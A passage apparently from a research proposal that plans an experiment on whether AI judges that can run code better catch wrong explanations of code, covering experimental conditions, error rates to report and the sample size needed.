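Comparing the second and third conditions would separate the effect of running code from the effect of reviewing the explanation a second time. The fourth would show how much worse judges do when they don't use their tools. The researchers should report the false acceptance and false rejection rates for each type of error, how often the judge ran anything, and whether it tried an input that exposed the error.

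Explanations that misstate the code's purpose would serve as a check, since running code can't reveal that error. If a judge that could run code also rejected more of these explanations, it would probably have become stricter in general. If it accepted more of them, successful tests might have made it trust claims it hadn't tested. This is plausible because judges in Cai and colleagues' study became more lenient when they saw support for an answer.

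The experiment would need more examples than most studies of explanations have used. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the false acceptance rate from 40% to 25%, researchers would need about 150 wrong explanations of each type, or fewer if they compared the verdicts on each explanation directly. They could start with Kiecker and colleagues' 71 wrong descriptions, which come with corrected versions and code that runs.
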